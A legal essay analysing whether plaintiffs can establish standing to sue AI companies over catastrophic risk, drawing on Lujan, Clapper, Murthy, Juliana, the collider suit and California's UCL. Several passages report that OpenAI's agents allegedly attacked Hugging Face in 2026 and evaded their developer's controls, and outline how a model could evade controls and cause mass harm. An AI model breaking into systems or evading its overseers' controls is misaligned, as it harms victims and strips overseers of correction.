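A private person suing an AI company has no sovereign territory and usually no procedural right of this kind. A homeowner whose beach is disappearing has lost land just as the state has, but she must meet the ordinary standing requirements. Even states may be losing their advantage. In 2023, when the Court rejected a suit by Texas and Louisiana over immigration arrests, Justice Gorsuch suggested that lower courts stop relying on special solicitude for states.

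### A harm that would strike everyone on Earth

Suppose Ortiz drops the claim about her server and alleges instead that the company's next model could kill everybody, including her. Her own death would be a personal injury, but everyone else faces the same threat, so it is unclear whether her claim is a personal injury or a generalized grievance.

She argues that death is about as concrete as a harm can be, and that she would suffer her own death whether or not anyone else died. Justice Kennedy wrote in *Lujan* that "it does not matter how many persons have been injured" if the plaintiff's own injury is concrete and personal. Denying standing because many people share an injury would also give the least judicial protection against the largest harms. The Supreme Court made this point in a 1973 case about railway freight rates, reasoning that if shared injuries did not count, "the most injurious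 and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody."

The company would point to Chief Justice Roberts's dissent in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Roberts thought that harm to humanity at large was hard to reconcile with the requirement of a personal injury, and that elected officials should deal with it. If a threat to everyone gives everyone standing, any of more than 300 million Americans could ask a judge to set national policy on it, and the injury requirement would exclude no one. The relief would also benefit Ortiz's neighbours as much as it benefited her, which the majority in *Lujan* counted against a plaintiff.

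Ortiz has the stronger argument here. The passage in *Lujan* about relief that benefits everyone equally concerns a plaintiff who claims "only harm to his and every citizen's interest" in the proper application of the law. A person who fears being killed is claiming more than that. The Chief Justice's concern about national policy is serious, but a judge can address it when considering whether the threat is imminent and whether a court can do anything about it. Ortiz would have more trouble on both points. She would do well to plead the danger to her clinic too, because a judge could accept that injury without deciding whether everyone has standing.

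### When someone else does the harm

Causation is difficult to show when an independent third party directly caused the plaintiff's injury. In the Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms such as Facebook and Twitter to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The platforms had removed or restricted the posts, but the plaintiffs sought an order against the officials, which a lower court granted.

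Six justices held that none of the plaintiffs had standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started doing so before most of the officials' messages. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun limiting the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacted the company about such content. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction rather than damages, past restrictions mattered only as evidence of future ones. By the time Hines sued in 2022, the officials had largely stopped pressing the platforms.

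The majority criticised the lower court for treating the officials, the platforms and the plaintiffs each as a single group. For each defendant, at least one plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that that defendant's conduct would lead a platform to restrict her speech in the near future. A federal judge hearing a case against five AI companies would apply the same rule, so evidence about OpenAI's agents would not by itself establish standing to sue Meta.

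Ortiz has a similar problem, because the company would release the model but a criminal would attack the clinic. Hackers broke into clinics before they had AI, just as Facebook restricted posts before the White House contacted it, and they might use another company's model. Ortiz therefore needs evidence that the release will probably make an attack on a clinic like hers more likely. A general prediction that criminals will misuse AI would not help, but reports of criminals using the company's earlier models against small medical offices would, as would internal tests in which the new model broke into the records software she uses.

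Under *Murthy*, a plaintiff can rely on third parties, such as hackers, who "will likely react in predictable ways", without needing them to testify about their plans. The phrase comes from a 2019 case in which several states argued that a citizenship question on the national census would discourage noncitizens from responding, and that the states would lose seats in Congress and federal money as a result. Refusing to answer the census is illegal, but the justices still accepted the prediction because past surveys supported it. A criminal's choice to break the law therefore does not automatically relieve the AI company of responsibility at this stage.

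The causal chain is shorter when a model acts without a criminal's involvement, as OpenAI's agents allegedly did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could argue that it had forbidden the conduct, but it would have trouble describing its own software as the kind of independent decision-maker that broke the chain in *Murthy*. Hugging Face could probably establish causation for its own losses. A plaintiff the agents never affected would still have to show that she is likely to be harmed in the future.

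### Whether a court order would help

Redressability is often easy to show once a plaintiff has shown causation, because stopping the conduct usually stops the harm. But it was the main obstacle in *Juliana v. United States*, the best-known American climate case. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015, arguing that its support for fossil fuels violated a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They asked the court to make the government plan how to phase out fossil fuel emissions and reduce the carbon dioxide already in the air.

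In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs by two votes to one. All three judges accepted that at least some of them had been personally harmed. One had left her home because water was scarce, and another had repeatedly fled flooding. The court also found enough evidence of causation for a trial, because the United States had produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions since 1850.

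The majority then asked whether an order was likely to relieve the injuries and whether a judge had the power to issue it. It doubted that an order would help, because the plaintiffs' own experts thought that solving the problem would take much more than ending federal support for fossil fuels. But it based its decision on the judge's lack of power. A judge would have had to supervise national energy policy for decades, which the majority thought was a job for Congress and the President. Judge Josephine Staton, in dissent, compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences against an approaching asteroid.

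The plaintiffs amended their complaint to ask mainly for a declaration that the government was violating their rights, and the trial judge, Ann Aiken, let them continue. In May 2024 the appeals court ordered her to dismiss the case without another chance to amend. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, and the suit ended without a trial almost ten years after it began.

Ordering an AI company not to train a more capable model would require less of a judge than the plan requested in *Juliana*. The order would apply to a private company and prohibit one activity, and nobody would have to redesign the US energy supply. The more a plaintiff wants the judge to supervise how the company makes AI safe, the more her request resembles the *Juliana* plan, which the court refused to oversee.

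The Supreme Court took a more generous view of redressability in *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), although the plaintiffs were fuel companies. They challenged federal approval of California rules that required carmakers to sell more electric cars and cut average emissions. California replied that demand for electric cars had risen so much that carmakers would build the same cars without the rules, so the fuel companies would gain nothing by winning. The appeals court agreed that the fuel companies had not proved otherwise.

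Seven justices reversed that decision. They held that even "one dollar" of extra revenue would be enough, and said common sense suggested that removing limits on petrol cars would lead to more petrol sales. California itself had estimated that its rules would reduce demand for petrol by more than $10 billion in 2030. The majority also wondered why California was defending the rules so tenaciously if they made no difference. It warned judges against denying standing based on guesses about how a changing market would respond.

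Justice Jackson complained in dissent that the Court had refused to apply the same theory for less powerful plaintiffs. But the ruling could help people with very different aims if lower courts apply it evenly. *Diamond in the Rough*, in the *Vermont Journal of Environmental Law*, discusses its possible use in environmental justice suits, where standing has long been a major obstacle. The fuel companies had advantages that most AI plaintiffs lack. Their injury was financial and already under way, and they could quote their opponents' own figures for it.

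### The foreign-developer objection

An AI company facing a federal suit over catastrophic risk would probably argue that stopping it, or even stopping every American developer, would not make the plaintiff safer. The argument has five steps:

1. The plaintiff's injury is the risk that advanced AI will kill or seriously harm her.
2. An order would bind only the companies she has sued.
3. Other developers, including some abroad that an American judge cannot control, would continue and could build equally dangerous systems.
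4. She would therefore face about the same risk with the order as without it.
5. A federal court may not grant an order that is unlikely to relieve the plaintiff's injury, so she has no standing.

The fifth step is settled law. The closest precedent for the rest is a part of *Lujan* that only four justices joined, so it does not bind lower courts. American aid had paid for less than 10% of the Sri Lankan project, and these justices saw no evidence that withdrawing it would stop the work or save any animals. They suggested that withdrawal might make things worse, because the American agency was supposed to reduce the damage to wildlife. AI companies could similarly argue that if a careful developer stops, the work is left to careless ones. Justice Stevens disagreed about Sri Lanka because he thought a foreign government would likely change a project to keep American money.

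The plaintiff's main reply is that the fourth step does not follow from the third, because an order can reduce a risk without eliminating it. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the agency argued that growing emissions from China and India would outweigh any American cuts. The majority answered that American cuts would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere, and that this was enough. *Diamond* supports this reasoning, since the fuel companies had to show only that a ruling would relieve some of their loss.

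The two sides would have to dispute how much risk other developers would add if a court stopped the defendants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ortiz has a 1% chance each year of dying in an AI catastrophe, with five American companies contributing 0.6 percentage points and foreign developers 0.4. A court orders the American companies to stop, and foreign developers then hire some of their researchers and win their customers, which raises the foreign contribution to 0.7 points. Her total risk still falls from 1% to 0.7%. The objection succeeds only if the foreign contribution grows by at least 0.6 points. If she had sued just one company that contributed 0.12 points, its rivals would need to add only that much risk to cancel the benefit, and American rivals with similar models might do so within months. Suing all the leading developers together therefore strengthens her case on redressability,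 although she must establish standing against each of them.

The comparison with climate change is imperfect. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the harm, so any cut in emissions helps a little. If a single sufficiently capable AI system could cause the catastrophe, stopping the leading companies might only delay it until someone else builds that system. A delay would still benefit people who would otherwise die sooner, and it would give researchers time to find safeguards. But a judge may hesitate to order a halt based on a forecast about foreign laboratories. The *Juliana* majority also thought that slowing the harm might not be enough for plaintiffs who, unlike Massachusetts, had no procedural right.

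American policy gives the plaintiff some evidence. Swenson says President Trump supports rapid development and wants to keep the United States ahead of competitors such as China. If American companies are ahead, an order against them would restrain the developers closest to the most dangerous capabilities. Ortiz could add, borrowing from *Diamond*, that companies cannot warn that an injunction would be disastrous and also claim that it would change nothing. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an injunction could end American companies' lead without reducing anyone's risk of death.

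A plaintiff can avoid much of this dispute by defining her injury more narrowly in the first step. Every developer in the world is relevant if she complains of AI risk in general, but if her complaint is that one company's agents keep breaking into her system, an order against that company relieves the injury even if others continue. Ortiz's original request, for safeguards on a particular model before its release, falls between the two. Foreign developers would matter to her case only to the extent that hackers could switch to a foreign model that was just as good at breaking into her server.

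## When a risk of future harm counts as an injury

Ortiz wants safeguards before anyone attacks her clinic, so the only injury she can claim in federal court is a risk of future harm. Judges count only some risks as injuries, and the Supreme Court has never specified how likely the harm must be. It has worded the threshold in several ways, and Ortiz's chances depend a good deal on which wording her judge applies.

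### "Certainly impending" harm and "substantial risk"

The strictest standard requires a future harm to be "certainly impending". Five justices applied it in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). A 2008 law let the government intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without first showing a court that each target was probably a foreign agent. American lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued the day the law passed. They spoke regularly to people the government might suspect of terrorism, and thought the government would probably intercept those conversations.

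The majority answered that this would take five events. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, rely on the new law rather than its other powers, win approval from the court that oversees foreign surveillance, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch a conversation with one of these plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could not prove even the first because the government keeps its targets secret, but the majority held that they still had the burden of proof.

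The plaintiffs also said they were already paying to avoid the risk, for instance by travelling to have conversations in person. An appeals court had accepted this argument because it found their fear reasonable. The Supreme Court rejected it because it would let people "manufacture standing" by spending money on a danger too uncertain to support a suit by itself. If Ortiz pays $3,000 to take her patient records offline, the expense counts as an injury only if the threat to her server was already serious enough to support a suit.

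In a footnote, the majority conceded that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, but said the plaintiffs would fail that test too. The footnote became more important a year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group had planned a billboard accusing Steve Driehaus, an Ohio congressman, of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". Ohio made it a crime to tell certain lies about candidates. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission, and a panel found that the group had probably broken the law. The group then challenged the statute in federal court. Driehaus lost the election and dropped his complaint, but the group continued its suit because it wanted to say similar things in future.

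All nine justices let the case proceed. Justice Thomas wrote that a future injury may count if it is certainly impending or there is a substantial risk of it. He reasoned that the group faced a credible threat of enforcement because the commission had already acted against it once and anyone, including a political opponent, could file the next complaint.

SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014) pointed out that any certainly impending harm is also a substantial risk, so in practice a plaintiff should need to prove only a substantial risk. It also noted that the Court had limited its holding to "the circumstances of this case" and might demand more where free speech is not at stake. Ortiz cannot use the credible-threat test directly, because it protects people whom a law may punish. *TransUnion* did not set a numerical threshold for risk either.

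### Large organisations and small risks

Some organisations have tried to reach the threshold by adding up small risks to many members. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case was about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so exposes people to more ultraviolet radiation. A treaty had banned it from 2005 except for critical uses, and NRDC, an environmental group, thought the agency's exceptions were too generous. Its expert expected the 16.8 million pounds of new production to cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

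In March 2006 the judges dismissed the case because the risk to any one member in a given year was trivial. They changed their minds in August, after the agency's expert explained that annual figures were impractical and that lifetime risk was a better measure. The industry's expert put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the agency's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop cancer because of the rule. The judges held that this was enough for standing, but declined to say whether standing should depend on numbers. NRDC then lost on the merits, because the international decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

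The same court was much more skeptical of a claim by Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing the AI companies. In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), the group argued that a federal rule on tyre-pressure warning lights was too weak, and that some of its 130,000 members would have crashes that a stricter rule would prevent. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, agreed that a crash injures each victim personally, however many victims there are, but he doubted that the harm was imminent. By the group's own account, the weak rule would injure several hundred Americans a year out of 300 million, and nobody could say who or when. In his view, each member's claim was remote, and combining 130,000 of them did not change that.

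Kavanaugh also refused to treat the extra risk as an injury in itself. He reasoned that a risk is abstract and that everyone faces it equally. If risk alone counted as an injury, lawyers could also describe any possible future harm as a present risk, which would eliminate the requirement that harm be imminent.

But earlier decisions, including the one on methyl bromide, bound Kavanaugh, and he drew a two-part test from them. The plaintiff must show that the defendant substantially increased the risk of harm, and that the resulting risk is itself substantial. If a defendant doubles someone's chance of a crash from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5 million, the plaintiff probably fails the second part. A homeowner who already has a 30% chance of flooding passes the second part, but she fails the first if the defendant has added only a hundredth of a percentage point. Kavanaugh gave no numerical thresholds,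 saying only that judges must be very strict about both parts.

The court then let Public Citizen submit figures, but found them unreliable in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008). The group's statistician estimated that the tyre pressure the agency chose for triggering the warning light raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. That risk is higher than the one in the methyl bromide case, and the harm is worse. The estimate implies about 2 to 11 deaths among the members. But the statistician had included recalled tyres, which often fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which the group's preferred trigger would give an earlier warning and ignored the 39% in which the warning would come later.

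His other calculations also failed. Public Citizen objected that the light could take 20 minutes to come on. He estimated the danger of this delay from the length of people's commutes, which left out other trips made by people with short commutes. Public Citizen also objected that the system might not work with replacement tyres. It had told the agency that either of two alternatives would be acceptable, but it compared the rule with only one of them.

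The judges therefore never decided whether a risk of the claimed size would have been enough. They said they would have dismissed the case earlier if they had been bound only by Supreme Court precedent. Judge David Sentelle wanted to stop counting probabilistic harm as an injury altogether, warning that courts would otherwise look "more and more like legislatures".

The Supreme Court considered group size a year later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*. Environmental groups had challenged rules that exempted small Forest Service projects, such as selling timber after a fire, from public comment. They settled over one sale in the Sequoia National Forest but wanted to keep challenging the rules elsewhere. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought it realistic that the rules would soon injure some of their members. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected this as "a hitherto unheard-of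 test for organizational standing", according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. The Court ruled five to four that the groups had to identify a particular member who faced an imminent injury.

The methyl bromide ruling is hard to reconcile with *Summers*, because nobody could name the two to four members who would get cancer. NRDC might reply that any member it named would bear the risk, since everybody lives under the same ozone layer, whereas most members of a forest group will never visit the forest at issue. But a named member can offer only her own 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer.

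### Separate harms and a single catastrophe

Even if judges allowed groups to add up their members' risks, doing so would help only with some kinds of harm. Suppose an organisation has 500,000 members and each faces an independent 1 in 200,000 risk. The expected number of victims is 500,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5. The chance that every member escapes harm is (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one is harmed is about 92%. Justice Breyer could reasonably call that a realistic likelihood.

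Now suppose the danger is a single catastrophe that has a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening and would kill all the members. The expected number of deaths among members is still 2.5, but the chance that at least one member dies is only 1 in 200,000, the same as for a person who sues alone. Recruiting another 500,000 members would double the expected deaths but would not change that chance.

Many AI harms fall between separate and completely shared risks. Hackers who attack different clinics cause mostly separate injuries, although one flaw in popular records software could expose thousands of clinics at once. Human extinction is a completely shared risk, so a large membership would not help a nonprofit suing over it, even under the test that the *Summers* majority rejected.

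### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest American precedent for a suit over a shared catastrophe is *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008). In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who both lived in Hawaii, asked a federal court there to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists smash beams of particles together. They alleged that the collisions might destroy the Earth in any of three ways:

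- A runaway reaction could convert the whole planet into a strangelet, a lump of exotic matter.
- A microscopic black hole could form, and the Earth would fall into it.
- A magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, could set off another runaway reaction.

The defendants included the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had helped pay for the collider, and CERN, the European organisation that built and runs it. The plaintiffs argued that the American agencies should have studied the environmental risks first.

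The plaintiffs filed their own affidavits and acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do. The government filed a review by CERN's safety assessment group, which found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. Three physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, submitted a brief against the suit. A judge might have wondered how far to trust CERN's review of its own machine. But *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) observed that independent experts were hard to find because every physicist had a personal stake, either wanting a career in the field or fearing death from a black hole.

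Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 without ruling on standing or having to choose between the experts. The law on environmental studies applies only to a "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's governing council. Courts had found no major federal action in earlier projects with a similar share of federal money. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but said Congress had not passed the environmental law to allow that debate to be held in federal court.

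Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the same court that rejected *Juliana*, upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) because he lacked standing. Physicists had by then been colliding protons at the new machine for nine months. Wagner needed to show a credible threat of harm, but he had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". He also failed on causation and redressability, because CERN controlled the collider and the plaintiffs had never properly served it with the complaint, so an order against the American agencies would have changed nothing.

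AI companies will probably cite this decision, but it is a weak precedent. It is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and the judges decided the injury question in a few sentences without discussing the physics. Their point about CERN does not help Anthropic or OpenAI, which run their own systems and are subject to US courts.

Johnson found that no suit against the collider had reached a ruling on the merits. He wrote partly to prepare judges for the next doomsday case, which he said might involve artificially intelligent machines. He suggested that a judge who cannot evaluate the science should examine how the safety assessment came about, including whether its theory might be defective and whether its authors had reasons to be biased. A judge could do the same with an AI company's safety report.

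The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has remained strict about uncertain harms. In April it rejected a suit by young people who could not show that EPA policies had harmed them (Clark, *9th Circuit rejects youth climate lawsuit against EPA*, 2026). In June it rejected another over President Trump's fossil fuel orders, finding the alleged injuries too speculative to trace to the orders (Law360, *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths' Climate Change Suit*, 2026).

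### What executives' odds and the 2026 incidents add

Unlike the collider's builders, who said it was safe, some of the people building AI say that it may not be, and the nonprofits emphasize this. The complaint by Platkin LLP accuses the companies of assigning "intolerably high odds" to disaster. Amodei's figure of about 25% is 50,000 times the cancer risk that was enough to count as an injury in the methyl bromide case. It would be awkward for a company to tell a judge that its own chief executive's fears were fanciful.

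But Amodei's figure is of limited use to a plaintiff. It is a personal judgment with no date attached, whereas both sides in the methyl bromide case relied on a quantitative model of how the pesticide would affect people's health. Things could also go "really, really badly" for the world without injuring a particular plaintiff. The D.C. Circuit rejected Public Citizen's estimate partly because it included the wrong tyres, so it would probably be more sceptical of a number with no published calculation behind it. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he gave neither a number nor a date.

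A more basic problem is that these executives were talking about the total risk from AI. The *Clapper* footnote requires facts showing that the defendant's own conduct has caused the substantial risk, and the first part of the *Public Citizen* test also concerns the increase in risk. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 25% if Anthropic trains its next model and 24.9% if it does not. That increase of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, is still 200 times the methyl bromide figure, so a plaintiff who could prove it would have a respectable argument. But Amodei's estimate is equally consistent with no increase, or with the view that a careful developer makes everyone safer. The plaintiff would need evidence of the increase, such as internal tests showing that the new model can do something dangerous that no existing model can.

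The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of what particular companies' systems do. In *Susan B. Anthony List*, the Supreme Court treated past enforcement as good evidence of a future threat. The Court is warier when a plaintiff cannot show that the harm is likely to recur. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had choked Adolph Lyons unconscious after a traffic stop. He could seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers would probably choke him again. If Hugging Face sought an injunction, it would likewise have to show that it would probably be attacked again. Ortiz's position is worse because no agent has attacked her yet.

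Past incidents could still help Ortiz estimate her risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents break into 40 of the country's 200,000 clinics each year and that a new model would double the rate. Her annual risk would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. She could easily call the increase substantial, but a strict judge might not consider a 1 in 2,500 risk substantial.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of a catastrophe. For AI to kill Ortiz along with everyone else, a company would have to build a far more capable model, and the model would have to pursue a harmful aim or obey someone who had one. The model would then have to evade its developer's controls, avoid being stopped in time, and have some means of killing people on that scale. The July incident is good evidence that agents can evade controls, and some evidence that people may react too slowly, since OpenAI took days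 to notice. But it is very little evidence that a model could kill everyone. A plaintiff has to show that the injury she relies on is likely enough, so she can't combine the frequency of the break-ins with the severity of extinction, which is a different injury.

A long chain of events is not always improbable. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is about 33%. The *Clapper* majority listed the steps without estimating the probability of any of them, so a plaintiff with good evidence for each step should present the probabilities before the judge focuses on the number of steps.

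### A lower threshold for extreme harms

Sand (2015), in *Standing Uncertainty*, argued that judges should read "substantial risk" as expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Most people would worry more about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying than about a 20% chance of losing $50, and this standard would rank the two risks the same way. If a judge valued a life at $10 million, the first risk would be an expected loss of $1,000 and the second an expected loss of $10. Sand would apply the standard to plaintiffs who, like those in *Clapper*, have already incurred some cost because of their fear. Sand notes that the law professor Jonathan Nash had gone further, proposing that courts accept any injury with a positive expected value.

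This idea is stronger when the feared harm is human extinction. Kavanaugh reassured Public Citizen's members that if a crash happened, state law might let them recover damages from whoever had unreasonably caused it, but nobody could sue after extinction. His worry about judges taking over the government's job also applies less when the defendant is a private company, although *TransUnion* shows that private companies benefit from strict standing rules too.

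The obvious objection is that a large enough harm could support standing almost no matter how unlikely it was. With eight billion people on Earth, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, more than the two to four cancers among its members that gave NRDC standing. Wagner would have had standing based on odds that would worry few physicists, and lawyers could get any weak case into court by alleging a bigger disaster. Companies could likewise claim that halting AI would prevent the discovery of a cure for some future plague. The judge would then have to compare two tiny probabilities without a reliable estimate of either.

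Standing depends on the plaintiff's own injury, so a judge would count only Ortiz's death, not everyone's, as this objection assumes. If her chance of dying is one in a billion, her expected loss is one cent, and a judge could reject her claim without any special rule about doomsday. Judges would still have to set a minimum well above the one dollar that was enough in *Diamond*, because at this valuation a 1 in 10 million chance of death is worth a dollar. This reasoning also weakens the case for treating extinction differently, since for standing purposes it would injure Ortiz no more than a fatal car crash. Supporters of different treatment would have to rely on the argument that no remedy would be possible after extinction.

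A cautious version of the rule would accept a lower probability of harm only where nobody could sue afterwards, and would still require evidence of how the harm would happen and how much the defendant adds to the risk. The Supreme Court has not adopted anything like this, and Kavanaugh, who was very sceptical of small risks in 2007, later wrote the majority opinion in *TransUnion*.

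## Advocacy groups as plaintiffs in federal and California courts

The nonprofits in *Irreplaceable v. Anthropic* rely on injury to themselves rather than on small risks to many people. They say the AI companies forced them to spend staff time and money dealing with a danger. Since 2024, federal courts have mostly stopped accepting this kind of injury as grounds to sue. California's courts still accept it under some conditions, which is probably one reason the groups sued there.

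### Suing on behalf of members

An organisation can also sue over its members' injuries. The Supreme Court set out the federal test in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977). North Carolina had banned state quality grades on closed crates of apples. This hurt growers in Washington, because buyers knew and trusted that state's strict grades. A Washington agency that promoted the apples, using fees from growers and dealers, sued on their behalf. The Court treated it as a trade association and let it sue because it met three conditions:

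- At least one member could have sued alone.
- The suit protected interests related to the organisation's purpose.
- Neither the claim nor the remedy required individual members to take part.

The last condition usually allows a group to seek an injunction but not damages, since each member would have to prove her own loss.

If Elena Ortiz joined an association of small clinics, the association could sue over the danger to her server and pay the lawyers. It would still have to prove that the risk to her, or to another member, was imminent and substantial. Public Citizen had this problem when it challenged the tyre-pressure rule. It still brings such cases, and its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions suits "on behalf of our members". Justice Thomas has questioned whether the Constitution permits such suits, but *Hunt*, which allows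 them, remains the law.

### The federal rule on an organisation's own injury

Groups that claim an injury of their own usually start with *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). HOME, a nonprofit in Richmond, Virginia, gave housing advice to people with low and moderate incomes. It suspected an apartment owner of steering Black and white renters to different buildings, so it sent testers who posed as renters. The owner told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had no vacancies, but told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court let HOME sue in its own name, reasoning that if the steering had "perceptibly impaired" HOME's counselling and drained its resources, HOME had suffered more than a setback to its "abstract social interests".

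Many lower courts came to read this generously, accepting that a group was injured if the defendant's conduct frustrated its mission and it spent money in response. The worry is that almost any advocacy group can meet this test by deciding to oppose something.

The Supreme Court acted on that worry in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations that oppose abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax the rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The associations said they had paid for their own studies of the drug, petitioned the agency and tried to educate the public, which drew resources away from other work. The justices unanimously held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against a policy. Justice Kavanaugh, who had been sceptical of Public Citizen's tyre case, wrote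 the opinion. He called *Havens* an unusual case and said HOME had standing because the apartment owner's false information had directly disrupted its counselling service. He compared HOME to a shop that sues a manufacturer for supplying defective goods.

The Ninth Circuit, whose older decisions on standing had been among the more generous, then had to decide which of them still applied. In *Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes*, voting groups challenged an Arizona law on cancelling the registrations of people who had registered in another county, saying they would have to spend money helping voters deal with it. In 2024 a panel ruled 2–1 that such spending was no longer enough for standing, and that a group must show direct harm to core activities it already carries out. In 2025 the court voted to rehear the case en banc, before a larger panel of its judges, and set the first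 opinion aside. The larger panel could overrule the circuit's older decisions or keep them where they were consistent with *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, but it could not restore a theory the Supreme Court had rejected.

An AI nonprofit could still meet the federal test if an AI company interfered with the nonprofit's own activities. If the company's AI agent broke into the group's computers and took its helpline down for a week, the group would have an ordinary injury. Paying researchers to write reports about dangerous agents looks much more like what the medical associations did.

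### California's requirement of lost money or property

California's courts can let more plaintiffs sue than federal courts can, because Article III does not bind them, but the state's voters have limited who can sue under the UCL. Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the general public without having lost anything. Critics complained that lawyers with no injured client were filing frivolous suits against small businesses. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the practice she is challenging. A group can no longer rely on its members' losses either, as Evans (2023) explains in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, the state supreme court's main decision on how this requirement applies to organisations. The clinic association that could sue for Ortiz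 in federal court would need a loss of its own to sue under the UCL.

Proposition 64 took its injury requirement from federal law, but it has its own causation rule and no redressability requirement. This helps AI plaintiffs a lot, because the argument that foreign developers would continue anyway could end a federal case at the outset but does not defeat standing under the UCL. A judge could still consider that argument before granting an injunction.

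The California Supreme Court made the loss fairly easy to show in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011). Kwikset sold locksets with a "Made in U.S.A." label that buyers said was false. The locksets worked, but the court held that buyers had lost money if an accurate label would have led them to buy something else or pay less. They did not have to prove an exact amount, and an "identifiable trifle" was enough. The court's other examples of economic injury included having to enter into a transaction "that would otherwise have been unnecessary", a phrase advocacy groups have relied on ever since.

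### The staff time in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*

The California Medical Association (CMA), founded in 1856, has more than 37,000 physician members. It objected to a policy, effective in 2009, that the health insurer Aetna adopted to reduce referrals by its network doctors to providers outside the network. Aetna threatened to drop doctors who kept making these referrals, and dropped some. Aetna said the policy was partly a response to doctors who had a financial interest in the places they sent patients. CMA thought Aetna was interfering with medical judgment.

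CMA learned of the policy in 2010 and sued in July 2012. Its general counsel estimated that staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy before the suit. They investigated it in order to advise doctors and the public, wrote a three-page guide for members, dealt with Aetna on behalf of affected doctors, and asked two state regulators to step in. At an assumed $60 an hour, that time was worth $12,000 to $15,000, though CMA may not have spent any extra money, since it would have paid the same salaries anyway.

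All seven justices of the California Supreme Court held that diverting staff time can be a loss under the UCL, disagreeing with the trial judge and the appeals court. Evans wrote for the court that an organisation has a finite amount of staff time, so when it moves people to a new problem it loses the value of what they would have done instead. That loss counts if the organisation was responding to a perceived threat to a genuine mission it already had. Money spent on UCL litigation, or on preparing for it, does not count.

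Aetna's best argument was that CMA had chosen to spend the time, since nobody had applied the policy to CMA and CMA could have ignored it. The court answered that doctors threatened by Aetna would foreseeably complain to CMA, the state's most prominent association of doctors, and that CMA would foreseeably help them. The court did not decide how close the causal connection has to be, because CMA's was close enough under any standard.

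Aetna also warned that lawyers could set up a group called "Californians for Fair Competition", do a little advocacy and then sue anyone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described a lawyer who founds a group for travel-industry transparency, hires one person, and a few weeks later "diverts" that person to writing letters to travel agencies. The justices thought such groups might well fail, because they would struggle to show a mission that made sense apart from the lawsuit, or real work that the employee had given up. They also refused to require that a plaintiff have done business with the defendant.

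The court held only that there was enough evidence of CMA's loss for a trial on the question. The case was then 11 years old, and the justices expressed no view on whether Aetna's policy was lawful. A similar delay over standing would be a serious problem for anyone trying to stop the next AI model.

### Whether the federal change affects the California rule

Evans relied heavily on federal decisions that had applied *Havens*. In one, a taxi drivers' alliance could sue because it had to counsel drivers facing suspension. In another, the Democratic Party could challenge a voter identification law because it would have to spend more to get its supporters to the polls. A year later, *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* undercut at least some of this reasoning. CMA's letters to regulators and public guidance look much like the petitions and public education that failed to give the anti-abortion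 doctors' groups standing in that case.

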